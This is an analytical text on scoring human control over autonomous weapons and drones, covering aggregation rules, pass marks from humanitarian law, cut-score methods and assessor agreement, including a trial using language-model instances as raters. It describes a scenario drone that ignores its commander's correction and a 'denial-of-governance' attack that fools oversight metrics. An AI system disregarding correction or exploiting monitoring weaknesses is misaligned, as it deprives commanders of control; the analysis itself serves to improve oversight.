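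Several refinements make a minimum sensitive to further deficits. *Multiset Ordering Constraints* (2009), a computer science paper, describes the "drowning effect", in which one poor score hides many good ones. Its remedy, leximin, sorts each system's scores from lowest to highest and compares the lowest scores, then the next lowest if those tie. The two lowest scores for the drones at minute 28 are 0.58 and 0.67. With an obedient third drone, they would be 0.58 and 0.71, so leximin would rank that case higher. But leximin produces only a ranking, and Sahoo's bands require a number.

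Another method adds a small share of the sum to the worst score. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) uses one thousandth, so that the worst score still dominates. For the drones, this would lower the total by about 0.0002 for the disobedience, which is enough to break a tie but far too little to change a band. A larger share would make the second deficit count for more, but would also let good scores compensate for bad ones again.

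The US Navy uses a blunter version. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Force Readiness Reporting* (2011) allows a Navy unit's overall readiness to be one level higher than its worst mission area if only that area is rated so low, but requires it to equal the worst if two or more areas share the lowest rating. This gives a second deficit a lot of weight, but a single deficit counts for less than it should. At minute 28 only the belief metric was in the restricted band, so this rule would not have restricted the drones.

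### What equal numbers mean

The third drone made 40 per cent of the change that the commander wanted. Sahoo requires at least 60 per cent for a moderate correction and would not certify a system that did worse. But the formula divides 0.4 by a target of 0.6, which gives 0.67, and the alert sounds only when the result is below 0.6. The commander would therefore get no correction alert, even though the drone had failed the requirement. The alert would sound only if the drone made less than 36 per cent of the change.

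The mistake is to use the threshold twice. The score has already been divided by the threshold, so a drone that barely meets the requirement scores 1, and any lower score is a failure. Sahoo seems to have overlooked this too, since the caption to a chart of the six metrics describes correction as below its alert level at minute 28.

The target also changes during the mission. At minutes 0 and 33 the correction scores equal the raw ratios, which implies a target of 1. With that target at minute 28, the correction score and the total would both have been 0.40, at the boundary of minimal autonomy. With a target of 0.6 throughout, the total at the start of the mission would have been 0.95 instead of 0.92.

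The budget metric errs in the other direction. Suppose an agent has used 65 per cent of its allowance. The remaining 0.35 is above the alert level of 0.3, so the commander gets no warning. Yet the total can't exceed 0.35, and a total that low suspends nearly all of the agent's autonomy, though the agent may only have spent what the commander gave it. One of Sahoo's drones, with a budget of 5.0, would not get that far. Once it had spent more than 2.0, the total would fall below 0.6 and the restricted band would freeze the rest of its budget, so the budget alert would never sound.

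The belief score depends on the maximum gap, for which Sahoo gives no value. The first row of the scenario implies a maximum of 1, since a gap of 0.05 gives a score of 0.95. The score of 0.58 at minute 28 therefore represents a gap of 0.42. If officials had set the maximum at 0.5, the same gap would have given a score of 1 − 0.42 / 0.5 = 0.16, and the drones would have gone into their safe state.

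Taking the minimum score avoids the weights that a weighted index needs, but it requires scales on which equal numbers mean equally serious shortfalls, because it compares the scores directly. Economists have a similar problem when they combine the welfare of different people. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that the rules they can use depend on which comparisons between people are possible, and that identifying the worst-off person requires comparing levels of welfare. *An outranking Choquet integral formulation for multi-criteria sorting problems with heterogeneous scales* (2019) discusses the need for comparable scales in a family of formulas that includes the minimum. Using cars rated on speed and fuel consumption, it concludes that the way an assessor puts the criteria on a common scale "fully influences the result".

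One remedy is to fix reference points on every scale before comparing scores. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes a method that sets two for each criterion, a reservation level (the minimum acceptable) and an aspiration level (the target). An assessor can subtract the reservation level from each score and report the smallest margin. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes a score of this kind, which is positive when every level has been exceeded and negative when at least one has been missed. At minute 28 the raw correction ratio is 0.20 below its requirement and belief is 0.02 below its alert level, so the correction ratio becomes the weakest condition. The remaining budget of 0.35 is 0.05 above its level and no longer restricts the agent.

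That is enough for a verdict, but placing an agent in one of five bands requires more reference points, because a shortfall of 0.20 in correction may be much worse than a shortfall of 0.20 in freshness. For each metric, someone would have to decide the value at which it alone justifies each restriction, which makes 24 judgments for six metrics and four boundaries. The agent would then go in the most restrictive band that any metric had reached.

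American readiness reports already use shared levels. According to an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a unit's overall level, from C-1 down to C-4, is normally the lowest of its levels for personnel, equipment and supplies on hand, equipment condition, and training. The levels describe how much of its wartime mission a unit can undertake, so a C-3 for training should be about as serious as a C-3 for equipment. The instruction also warns that the levels do not by themselves predict performance in combat. Air & Space Forces Magazine summarises a review of 19 mission areas from 2017 to 2019, in which these resource ratings improved in ten areas but mission capability ratings improved in only five.

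Even with comparable scales, Sahoo's score can miss a serious failure, because two of the metrics are averages. Suppose testers give an agent twenty instructions, and it understands nineteen perfectly but completely misreads the last, an order to abort. Its interpretation score is 0.95, the same as the drones had at the start of their mission. If one drone in eight ignores its orders, the swarm metric is 0.875, which is within normal operations. Sahoo leaves this metric at 1.0 at minute 28, despite the third drone. Taking the minimum stops a high score on one metric from hiding a low score on another, but an average can still hide a failure within a single metric. The belief metric avoids this by using the largest gap.

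### When one metric decides everything

If the total depends only on the weakest condition, improving any other condition doesn't raise it. European river basin organisations make this complaint about the "one out, all out" principle, objecting that the overall status of groundwater doesn't always reflect progress in its chemical status (Water News Europe, *European river basin organisations plea for revision 'One out all out' principle*). This matters because people can adjust their actions more easily when they know how far they have come towards a goal (Doorn, Edvardsson Björnberg and Hansson, 2026, *Rationality Criteria for Complex Goal Systems*). An engineer who greatly improves a munition's training programme and sees no change in the munition's score may reasonably wonder whether to continue.

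Gray defends the water rule in *A river without fish is not a healthy river*, arguing that it holds polluters and policymakers to account. Scoring by the weakest condition seems right for deciding whether people control a weapon well enough, since better training doesn't help a crew that can't stop the munition.

For tracking progress, Sahoo's proposal to display all six metrics beside the total largely meets the objection, because the commander can also see improvements and further deficits that the total omits. However, the display is only as good as the scales, and it adds to the demands on operators, which Sahoo concedes still need study.

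A faulty sensor is harder to deal with. If a broken clock puts freshness at 0.10, the drones go into their safe state even though the other five metrics are excellent. Random errors also tend to pull a minimum down. The display shows the commander which metric is responsible, but the restriction stays in place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let a unit's commander raise or lower the overall level if the report states the reason. A similar power would help with a broken clock, but it would also let an impatient commander dismiss a genuine warning.

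An adversary can produce the same effect deliberately. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance": by degrading one metric, an attacker can make the drones restrict themselves without attacking them directly. Forcing one of six metrics to 0 lowers their equally weighted mean by at most 0.17 but lowers their minimum to 0. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret, varying them randomly within approved ranges, and including such attacks in tests. Secrecy won't stop an attacker who can push a metric from 0.95 to 0.10, because the exact threshold hardly matters for a drop that large.

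A mean resists this attack only because it also responds weakly to real failures. In the scenario, the false data had deceived three drones, so restricting them was sensible. Independent evidence for each metric, such as a second sensor, would distinguish forged failures from real ones better than a formula that reacts less to low scores. The harm from a false alarm depends on the system. Surveillance drones lose a few minutes of observation, but a ship whose air defences power down during a missile attack may not survive.

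Inflating a minimum is harder than lowering it, because every low metric has to rise, but whoever sets the scales can still do it. The budget metric was 0.71 at minute 33 and could not recover by itself, because spending is cumulative. For the total to reach 0.86 twelve minutes later, someone must have replenished the drone's budget or roughly doubled it, although the scenario mentions neither. The drones therefore returned to normal operations partly because they had a larger allowance for irreversible actions.

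## Setting floors and pass marks

The drones returned to normal operations because their total rose above 0.8, but using a minimum doesn't justify setting the boundary there instead of at 0.7. The floors of a conjunctive rule and the pass mark of a weighted index also need justification. The pass mark is harder to interpret because a total of 0.75 doesn't describe any particular ability.

Legal texts don't give numbers for floors or pass marks. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 asked states to ensure that people can "adequately" anticipate and control a weapon's effects, that the weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission without them, and that they can deactivate it in a "timely" manner. "Timely" is the easiest of these words to turn into a number. The weapon must be stopped before it does harm, so an engineer who knows how it attacks can calculate how long a crew has. If a munition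 begins its final dive 960 metres from the target and flies at 40 metres a second, a crew that notices a mistake at the start of the dive has 24 seconds to stop it. "Adequately" can't be calculated this way, because someone must first decide how many mistaken attacks are tolerable.

### A pass mark from a formula

Nayak and colleagues try to derive their pass mark from humanitarian law. They base it on a reference system that is supposed to only just satisfy two legal rules. The system's scores for Understand, Predict, Time and Audit come from distinction, the duty to attack only military targets, and its score for Override comes from proportionality, the ban on excessive civilian harm.

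Let π be the probability that the most civilian-like of the weapon's possible targets is civilian, and let R be the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. The reference system scores 1 − 1/R on Override and π on the other four conditions, so with the index's weights the pass mark is

M = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R).

With π at 0.85 and R at 15, the pass mark is 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875. If the most civilian-like target is certainly civilian, π is 1 and the pass mark rises to 0.70 + 0.28 = 0.98.

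| R | Floor for Override | Pass mark, π = 0.85 | Pass mark, π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.835 | 0.940 |
| 15 | 0.93 | 0.875 | 0.980 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.889 | 0.994 |

Nayak and colleagues report the pass mark's narrow range, from 0.835 to 0.889, as a sign of robustness. Even an infinite R, which would tolerate no civilian harm, would raise the pass mark only to 0.895. But the floor for Override moves from 0.80 to 0.98. Since they also want assessors to check each condition against its floor, the choice of R matters much more than the pass mark's narrow range suggests.

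The paper describes R = 15 as a design choice and says that no court has adopted it. Humanitarian law doesn't state a ratio, and one would be hard to calculate because military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit. To apply R = 15 to an attack on a bridge, an officer would have to decide how many civilian injuries equal one fifteenth of the military advantage of destroying it.

### From a ratio to a stop button

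Even if everyone agreed on R, it isn't obvious why a ratio of advantage to harm should determine how good an abort mechanism must be. Nayak and colleagues state that proportionality governs Override but don't explain how that leads to 1 − 1/R.

It is possible to construct an argument for them. Let A be the military advantage of an attack, H the civilian harm if nobody intervenes, and s the share of that harm that the abort mechanism prevents. The remaining harm is (1 − s)H. For the advantage to be at least R times as large,

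s ≥ 1 − A / (R × H).

This equals 1 − 1/R only when A equals H, that is, when the attack would do as much harm as good if nobody intervened. Suppose R is 15. If the harm would be a fifteenth of the advantage, the attack meets the ratio without an abort. If the harm would be ten times the advantage, the mechanism has to prevent more than 99 per cent of it. The required quality therefore depends on how the attack's harm compares with its advantage, which the formula 1 − 1/R leaves out.

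The argument also wrongly treats the Override score as the share of harm prevented. An abort that scores 0.5 because its channel is unreliable might prevent nearly all the harm in one operation and none in the next.

The other half of the formula is even harder to justify. An 85 per cent chance that a target is civilian sets the required Audit score at 0.85, apparently because both numbers run from 0 to 1. The requirements should rise with the danger to civilians, but here they can also fall to zero. If every possible target is certainly military, π is 0 and the pass mark is 0.28. A weapon that scores 0.95 on Override and 0 on everything else then passes with 0.285, even though nobody understands it or can predict what it will attack.

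The floor for Override is 0.93 for every value of π, so it is the same whether the possible targets are warships or hospitals. Yet a reliable stop button is one of the first things most people would want near a hospital.

### A ban that a good score can satisfy

The pass mark of 0.98 is supposed to deal with weapons aimed at wholly civilian targets. Humanitarian law bans such attacks outright, and the GGE on LAWS draft repeated the ban for autonomous weapons. Nayak and colleagues say that their framework does not certify attacks on civilian infrastructure as lawful and that none of the systems they scored reaches 0.98. But a system with perfect scores would reach it. No finite value of R prevents this, because the pass mark for wholly civilian targets is 1 − 0.3/R, which is always below 1.

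Good control doesn't make an unlawful attack any more acceptable. Suppose a state builds a cyber weapon to shut down one particular hospital. The state can name the target in advance, so the weapon scores 1 on Predict. Its engineers know exactly how it behaves, an operator could abort the attack at any moment over several hours, and an outside body can read the full log. The weapon's total score is 1, but the attack is still a war crime, and the control behind that score makes it easier to prove who is guilty.

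The same difficulty arises at π = 0.85. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so they may not aim at someone who is 85 per cent likely to be a civilian, however good their control over the weapon is.

The formula makes more sense if π describes what the weapon might hit by mistake. The more likely a mistake is to hurt civilians, the better the control should be, and 0.98 would then be a very high standard of care. But the ban on choosing civilian targets would still need its own veto.

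### System C and the cliff edge

Suppose the ministry stops trying to derive a threshold and sets a floor of 0.60 for each of the five conditions. System B, which scores 0.75 on every condition, passes. A hypothetical System C scores 1.0 on four conditions but 0.58 on the ability to intervene, so it fails even though its equally weighted total would be 0.92.

The scale runs from 1 for an instant stop to 0 for a stop that takes sixty seconds. The floor corresponds to 24 seconds, and System C's crew needs 25.2. System C should fail for the munition that dives from 960 metres, because its crew will be about a second too late even if they notice the mistake as the dive begins and understand the munition perfectly.

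If a crew is equally likely to notice a mistake at any moment between 10 and 60 seconds before impact, System C's crew would be in time in 70 per cent of cases, and a crew exactly at the floor in 72 per cent. The chance of being in time does not change sharply at 24 seconds, so the difference between a pass and a fail exists only because a line had to be drawn somewhere.

The floor may even exclude the safer weapon. System B's crew needs 15 seconds and would be in time in 90 per cent of cases, but System B is less predictable than System C and has looser limits. Suppose System B picks a wrong target in four launches out of a hundred, and System C in one. System B then makes about four unstopped mistakes in every thousand launches, and System C about three. These rates are invented, and if System B picked a wrong target in only two launches out of a hundred, it would be the safer of the two.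 A ministry that has such figures should use them to set the floor instead of choosing a round number.

A weighted index also has a sharp cutoff. If the pass mark is 0.75, System B scores exactly enough to pass and would fail if any of its scores fell by 0.01. Zieky and Perie describe the same problem in examinations in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*. Most tests cannot distinguish well between two candidates with very similar scores, yet one can pass while the other fails.

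### Passing every part, or passing on the total

Examiners have studied both rules with real and simulated candidates. The usual argument for a total score is that many questions measure ability more reliably than a few. Zieky and Perie write that if candidates must pass every part separately, the least reliable part controls whether they pass. But Zieky and Perie also think some abilities can't make up for the lack of others, so someone who reads English very well but can't speak it should not pass a test of both.

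Hambleton and Slater (1997) concluded in *Reliability of Credentialing Examinations and the Impact of Scoring Models* that the scoring rule and the policy for setting standards can substantially affect how accurately a professional examination passes and fails people. Yocarini (2019) summarises their simulation, among others, in *Testing in Higher Education*. When strong exercises could offset weak ones, mistaken passes were more likely than mistaken fails.

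Yocarini then compared 15 rules, using grades from first-year psychology students in Rotterdam to make the simulation realistic. It covered 144 combinations of circumstances, such as the number of tests and retakes, with 500 sets of 2,000 simulated students for each. Every student had true grades, which a real examiner never sees, and observed grades that included some luck. Grades ran from 1 to 10. These are averages over all the circumstances:

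| Rule | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass | All students misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 5.5 | 2% | 62% | 6% |
| At least 5.5 on every test | 31% | 21% | 24% |
| Average of at least 6.5 | 5% | 44% | 23% |
| At least 6.5 on every test | 42% | 7% | 10% |

Requiring a pass on every test let through fewer unqualified students than averaging the scores, but it also failed more qualified ones. Averaging made fewer mistakes overall when the threshold was 5.5, and requiring separate passes made fewer when it was 6.5.

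A student counts as "qualified" in a row if their true grades would satisfy that row's rule, so the word's meaning differs between rows. A student with seven true grades of 9 and one of 4 is qualified in the first row and unqualified in the second. The simulation measures how accurately each rule applies its own standard. Its results seem to favour floors for a ministry, whose main worry is mistaken passes, but they can't establish which standard is right.

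Yocarini also doubts the usual argument for totals, citing Haladyna and Hess (1999) on its assumption that the parts are highly correlated. The conditions of human control may not be, since a weapon can be easy to predict but almost impossible to stop, as with System A.

In an examination at Heidelberg, 147 medical students had to pass each of two written papers and a practical test. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, estimated how well the verdicts matched the students' true competence, using kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each part was fairly reliable, but kappa for the overall verdict was only 0.49. That was about as high as for the best single part, so the least reliable part did not by itself determine how reliable the overall verdict was.

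The figure was low largely because few students were unqualified, an estimated 2.3 per cent. Most of these were probably close enough to the pass mark to pass with a little luck. In a single sitting, 17 per cent of them would pass, rising to 53 per cent with the two retakes that the university allowed for each part, even if they learned nothing between attempts. A manufacturer who may resubmit an unchanged weapon has the same advantage, so a ministry that sets floors should limit the number of attempts or require the design to change between them.

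Möltner and colleagues suggest using two tests. The first has a high pass mark, and those who miss it take a second test designed to separate the barely competent from the rest. For System C, that would mean running many more trials of its abort mechanism before deciding whether 0.58 was really below 0.60.

The number of floors also matters. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* tested 13 trainee surgeons at eight stations, each with its own pass mark. Nine passed on their total score alone, and nine passed when they also had to pass at least half the stations. Only one passed all eight, so a veto at every station would have failed the other 12, including all but one, or perhaps all, of the senior trainees.

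Examiners could hardly accept failing candidates who should have passed, but a ministry might accept rejecting munitions that should have passed. A surgeon who fails by bad luck has lost something they deserved, whereas a munition doesn't deserve anything, though soldiers who needed it may suffer. Zieky and Perie regard the choice between wrongly passing and wrongly failing as a matter of values, but the answer is clear in some cases. For example, licensing a pilot who should have failed is worse than failing one who should have passed.

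### Asking a panel

Many examiners use a fixed percentage as the pass mark with little reason for choosing it. Ho, O'Malley and Vahid Roudsari (2025), in *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*, surveyed 26 lecturers at a Malaysian dental school where the pass mark is 50 per cent. Half thought that mark was fair, and only four knew of any method for setting a pass mark. In an earlier study that Ho and colleagues cite, an expert panel raised the pass mark for a dental examination from 50 to 54.6 per cent, and the share of students passing fell from 100 to 80 per cent. In a nursing examination, a panel's mark would have cut the pass rate from 93.4 to 52.9 per cent.

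Both panels used versions of a method that William Angoff described in 1971. Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 judges. The judges first agree on what a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass, would know. For each question, every judge then estimates what fraction of borderline candidates would answer correctly. Judges with very different estimates explain their reasons, and everyone may revise. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of these scores across judges becomes the provisional pass mark. Policymakers may adjust it.

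To set a floor for the ability to intervene, a panel would need test scenarios in place of questions. It would imagine a munition that people can only just stop well enough, and estimate how often its crew would succeed:

| Scenario | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A bus turns into the road in daylight | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| An enemy jams the radio link for ten seconds | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The crew is watching two munitions at once | 0.75 | 0.90 |
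| The target turns out to be an ambulance 15 seconds before impact | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.80 |

With only these two judges, the floor would be 0.75. Because of how the floor is set, a borderline munition would pass about half the time. If wrongly passing a munition is worse than wrongly failing one, the ministry should set the floor above the panel's figure.

Judges will find it hard to imagine the borderline munition. Teachers have seen many students who barely deserved to pass, but few people have watched many weapons on the edge of human control, and armed forces keep most of the test results secret. Zieky and Perie want judges to see how real candidates perform, as a check against absurd standards such as a three-minute mile. Rogers and Ricker (2006) say in *Epilogue* that judges then move their standards towards that performance. This could be a serious fault when the standards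 are for weapons. If the munitions now on sale are all hard to stop, judges who see their results will lower the floor, even though the floor needed might be one that none of them meets.

The choice of judges also affects the result. Zieky and Perie write that there is no "true" cut score, and that equally expert people will disagree. A panel of artillery officers would probably set a lower floor for recall than a panel of humanitarian lawyers. More training wouldn't remove the difference, because the two groups disagree about which risks are acceptable. A mixed panel at least has to argue about those risks openly.

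Setting a separate floor for each of five conditions in four settings would need 20 meetings. With 13 judges at each two-day meeting, that makes 520 days of expert time. Rogers and Ricker also thought it unclear how judges would cope with several distinct but related conditions. An index needs only one pass mark for each setting, but the panel would have to imagine a weapon that is borderline overall, and many different combinations of scores could produce one. The panel that Nayak and colleagues propose would avoid the question, since it would choose weights and leave R and π as they are.

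### Floors that vary with the surroundings

*Overcome the 60% passing score and improve the quality of assessment* argues that a fixed pass mark is unfair when one version of an examination is harder than another, because it gives an advantage to students who take the easier version. A panel would set a lower mark for the harder version so that both require the same ability.

Results from weapon trials also need to be adjusted for difficulty. A crew that stops its munition in 60 per cent of trials under heavy jamming may be better than one that manages 80 per cent with a clear signal. But the floor should also depend on where the weapon will be used, and it usually needs to be higher in the more difficult places. Stopping a munition over a town is difficult, but it also matters most there, so officials would be wrong to lower the floor as they might for a harder examination.

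A ministry might set the minimum score for the ability to intervene at 0.90 over a town and 0.60 on a desert road, and set no minimum over a small area of sea that the crew has surveyed and where the munition lasts four minutes. System B could then operate in the desert but not over the town, and the naval version of System A could operate only at sea. Because the result depends on both the weapon and the setting, the authorisation has to name the setting, and a commander who moves the weapon to a different setting needs a new authorisation.

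Floors that vary with context differ from compensation, although both can let a weapon with a poor abort function pass. The floor depends on the target and the surroundings, whereas compensation lowers the requirement because the weapon scores high on other conditions. An assessor can tell them apart by keeping the setting fixed and imagining that the weapon's accountability score rises from 0.75 to 1. If a weaker abort function then becomes acceptable, the rule allows compensation. Under the ministry's rule, the floor for the abort function in the town stays at 0.90.

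Limits on area and duration are a borderline case because they are a condition of control but also shape the surroundings. A four-minute limit gets the same score everywhere, but it should lower the floor for intervention only where it keeps others out of the way, as it did for the naval munition.

Neither the draft's "context-appropriate" nor the American "to the extent feasible" would prevent the floor from being lowered for weapons used over a town, where they are difficult to stop. A ministry can guard against this by fixing the floors for each kind of setting before it sees any weapon's scores. Otherwise an official who wants to approve System C can describe its setting as one where 0.58 is enough.

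## Agreement between assessors and the effect of their errors

Even if officials fix a floor of 0.60 in advance, an assessor still has to decide that System C scores 0.58 for the ability to intervene. A second assessor who watched the same trials might give it 0.62, and the weapon would pass. How often this happens depends on inter-assessor agreement, which is how closely scores match when independent assessors judge the same case by the same criteria.

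### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

For pass-or-fail judgements, the simplest measure is the share of cases on which two assessors agree. It can mislead, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they hardly look. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed share of agreements, and pₑ is the share that chance would produce given how often each assessor passes and fails, then

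κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Suppose two assessors judge whether crews can stop each of 100 munitions in time, and then judge another 100. When they disagree, each is stricter half the time.

| | Both pass | Both fail | Only one passes | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 74.5% | 0.61 |
| Second 100 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

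In the first batch each assessor fails 15 munitions, so chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. In the second batch each fails five, but they never fail the same munition. They still agree on 90 per cent of the munitions, but this is slightly less than the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is just below zero.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the cases:

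ICC = case variance / (case variance + assessor variance + error variance)

Variance measures spread. Assessor variance is large if some assessors are consistently more generous than others, and error variance covers whatever disagreement is left.

| | Assessor 1 | Assessor 2 | Case variance | Assessor variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different weapons | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.95 |
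| Three similar weapons | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.33 |

In both rows the second assessor scores every weapon exactly 0.10 higher. The ICC is much higher in the first row only because the weapons there differ more from each other. A high ICC therefore means that assessors can tell these particular cases apart, but their scores may still be too far apart for a pass mark.

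Neither coefficient measures accuracy. Two assessors who time a crew with the same slow stopwatch will agree perfectly and both be wrong. When assessors disagree, at least one must be wrong, so low agreement is a good reason to distrust the scores. High agreement is a weaker reason to trust them, especially if the assessors have a lot in common.

### Three instances of one language model

Nayak and colleagues used a language model to test whether their index is specific enough for independent raters to reach the same scores. Three instances of the model each scored all twelve cases, using the scoring criteria and a one-line summary of the public record for each case. None had access to the paper, the published scores or the other instances.

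The ICC was 0.97 for all the scores together. For individual conditions, it ranged from 0.84 (for Time) to 0.99. Nayak and colleagues conclude that the scores seem to depend on the criteria and very little on the scorer's judgment.

Some of that 0.97 comes from the choice of cases. Eleven are real operations under poor control, and the twelfth is the invented defensive system, which any rater could tell from the rest. Including the invented system more than doubles the variance of the published scores, from 0.022 to 0.050. If the model's scores were spread the same way and its errors stayed the same size, leaving out that case would lower the coefficient to about 0.93. That is still high, so the choice of cases can't be the main reason for the agreement.

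The raters' shared training probably matters more. Instances of one model are likely to interpret "emergent behaviour" in the same way and to draw on the same articles about Stuxnet, so using three of them is more like asking one person three times than asking three experts. The short summaries also left them little to disagree about. A one-line summary can't cover five conditions, and the index's rule is to use the lower fixed point when information is missing. Raters who followed that rule would have agreed on many low scores without judging anything.

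This may also be why the model scored every real operation below its published total, by 0.20 on average. The published totals for the eleven operations average 0.29, so the model's would average about 0.09. Nobody knows the true scores, and either set could be closer to them. But a ministry could not rely on an index that gave 0.29 in one office and 0.09 in another, however well the assessors within each office agreed.

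The verdicts on the real operations didn't change, since the highest of them scored only 0.37. The invented system had passed with 0.91, but all three instances gave it between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark of 0.875. Nayak and colleagues accept this and conclude that their index can reproducibly identify poor control, but that their only example of adequate control did not replicate.

They had already calculated that the invented system would fail if all its scores fell by 0.035. The best-scoring real operation, Volt Typhoon, would pass only if its scores rose by 0.215, and they considered the verdicts on real operations robust to "any plausible mis-scoring". That is too confident, because the model gave Volt Typhoon at most 0.37, compared with the published 0.66, so two sets of scores for one operation can plausibly differ by 0.29. The verdict stayed the same here because the model's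 score was lower than the published one.

### The missing human test

Nayak and colleagues designed a test with human assessors but did not run it. They propose that a panel including specialists in humanitarian law, AI governance and military or emergency-response work set the weights. A separate panel would score cases, and its agreement would be measured with a kappa or an ICC. Nobody seems to have published a study of how closely people agree when they score weapons on the conditions of human control.

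The nearest evidence is in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince, 2025), which reports interviews with twelve experts from philosophy, human factors, engineering and the military about eight systems, including a car, the Reaper drone, an anti-radar munition and a virus modelled on Stuxnet. The interviewers showed each expert three systems at a time and asked which two were alike in terms of control, and how. The experts produced 156 contrasts, such as continuous control versus control before launch, and each expert rated all eight systems on the contrasts they had produced.

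The interviewers added only one scale that all the experts used, from morally permissible to morally wrong, and opinions on it varied widely. Some experts thought it highly immoral to use a small drone that targets people by facial recognition, because they thought the recognition would be unreliable. Others saw no fundamental difference between that drone and the anti-radar munition. The experts often said they needed to know more about how an algorithm had been tested and where it would be used.

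The experts invented their own criteria, so this did not test agreement on fixed ones. A weapon can also be immoral even when people control it perfectly. But the result suggests that experts without shared definitions would disagree widely at first.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) measured human control, though not over weapons. In their experiment, 21 volunteers played a doctor who allocates scarce hospital beds during a pandemic with the help of software. One measure was the share of decisions that complied with ethical guidelines. The researchers acknowledge that compliance is partly subjective, but only one medical expert judged which choices complied, so they could not tell whether another expert would have judged differently.

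### How errors combine

Even without measured error rates for human assessors, one can calculate how a given error rate would affect each rule. Suppose that mistakes about different conditions are independent, so that a mistake about one does not change the chance of a mistake about another.

Under a conjunctive rule with five conditions, a sound weapon passes only if the assessor gets all five right. If the assessor has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing it on each condition, its chance of failing overall is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. That chance rises to 41 per cent if the error rate is 10 per cent per condition, and to 40 per cent if the error rate stays at 5 per cent but there are ten conditions. To keep wrongful failures to 5 per cent overall with five conditions, the assessor would need an error rate of about 1 per cent on each.

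The rule is much better at stopping bad weapons. If assessors miss a failed condition 5 per cent of the time, a weapon that truly fails one condition is approved in about 4 per cent of assessments, and one that fails two is approved in about 0.2 per cent.

In practice, assessors' mistakes are often linked. An assessor who is strict about one condition tends to be strict about others, and one who misjudges how well a crew understands a munition will probably also misjudge how well the crew can predict it. If the mistakes always occurred together, a sound weapon would fail the assessment only 5 per cent of the time instead of 23. The true figure is probably between the two.

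In a weighted index, independent errors partly cancel. If each score has a random error with standard deviation σ (roughly, its typical size), the error in the total has a standard deviation of

σ × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

With Nayak and colleagues' weights, the square root is √(0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.48, so the total's typical error is about half that of a single score. That may still be too large. If the errors in each score are typically 0.10 and follow a bell-shaped distribution, the invented defensive system would fall below its pass mark about 24 per cent of the time.

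Errors shared by all the conditions don't cancel. If an assessor scores every condition 0.20 too low, the total is also 0.20 too low, because the weights add up to 1.

Errors tend to lower a weakest-condition score rather than cancel out, because the lowest of several scores is often one that was measured too low. If five true scores are equal and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest measured score is on average 1.16 standard deviations too low. System B's true score is 0.75 on every condition. If its errors had a standard deviation of 0.10, its weakest-condition score would average 0.63, even though none of the five scores is biased.

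The bias grows with the number of conditions, reaching 1.27 standard deviations for the six metrics in Sahoo's score. It almost disappears when one condition is much weaker than the rest. For example, System A's lowest measured score will nearly always be the one for the ability to intervene, so its total will be right on average. Random error therefore distorts the total most for weapons that score about equally on every condition.

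Software also recalculates Sahoo's score throughout a mission, and each recalculation can introduce an error. If each had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly restricting the drones, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false restriction in 60 recalculations would be 45 per cent.

### Perfect assessors and System A

A weighted total is not necessarily the safest choice where assessors are unreliable. The next table gives the chance that each of the three munitions passes, first with typical errors of 0.10 in every score and then with no errors. The total uses equal weights and a pass mark of 0.75, and the floor for every condition is 0.60. For simplicity, the calculation allows scores with errors to exceed 1.

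| | Total, with errors | Total, no errors | Floors, with errors | Floors, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (0.10 for intervention, 0.95 for the rest) | 75% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| System B (0.75 for everything) | 50% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| System C (0.58 for intervention, 1.0 for the rest) | Almost 100% | 100% | 42% | 0% |

Better assessors would correct the mistakes that the floors produce, so System B would always pass and System C would always fail. Under the weighted total, better assessors would make System A's approval certain, although its crew can hardly stop it. The formula masks this deficiency, so more accurate scores cannot reveal it in the total.

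### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have much more experience applying such criteria. Before they combine several trials in a systematic review, they judge how much flaws in each trial could have distorted its result. For example, they ask whether the people who measured the outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received.

In 1999 Jüni and colleagues examined 17 trials that compared two forms of the anticoagulant heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery. They used each of 25 quality scales to separate the better trials from the worse ones. With six scales, the better trials found no significant advantage for the newer drug, low-molecular-weight heparin, while the worse trials found one. With seven scales, the reverse was true. With the remaining 12, the two groups gave similar results.

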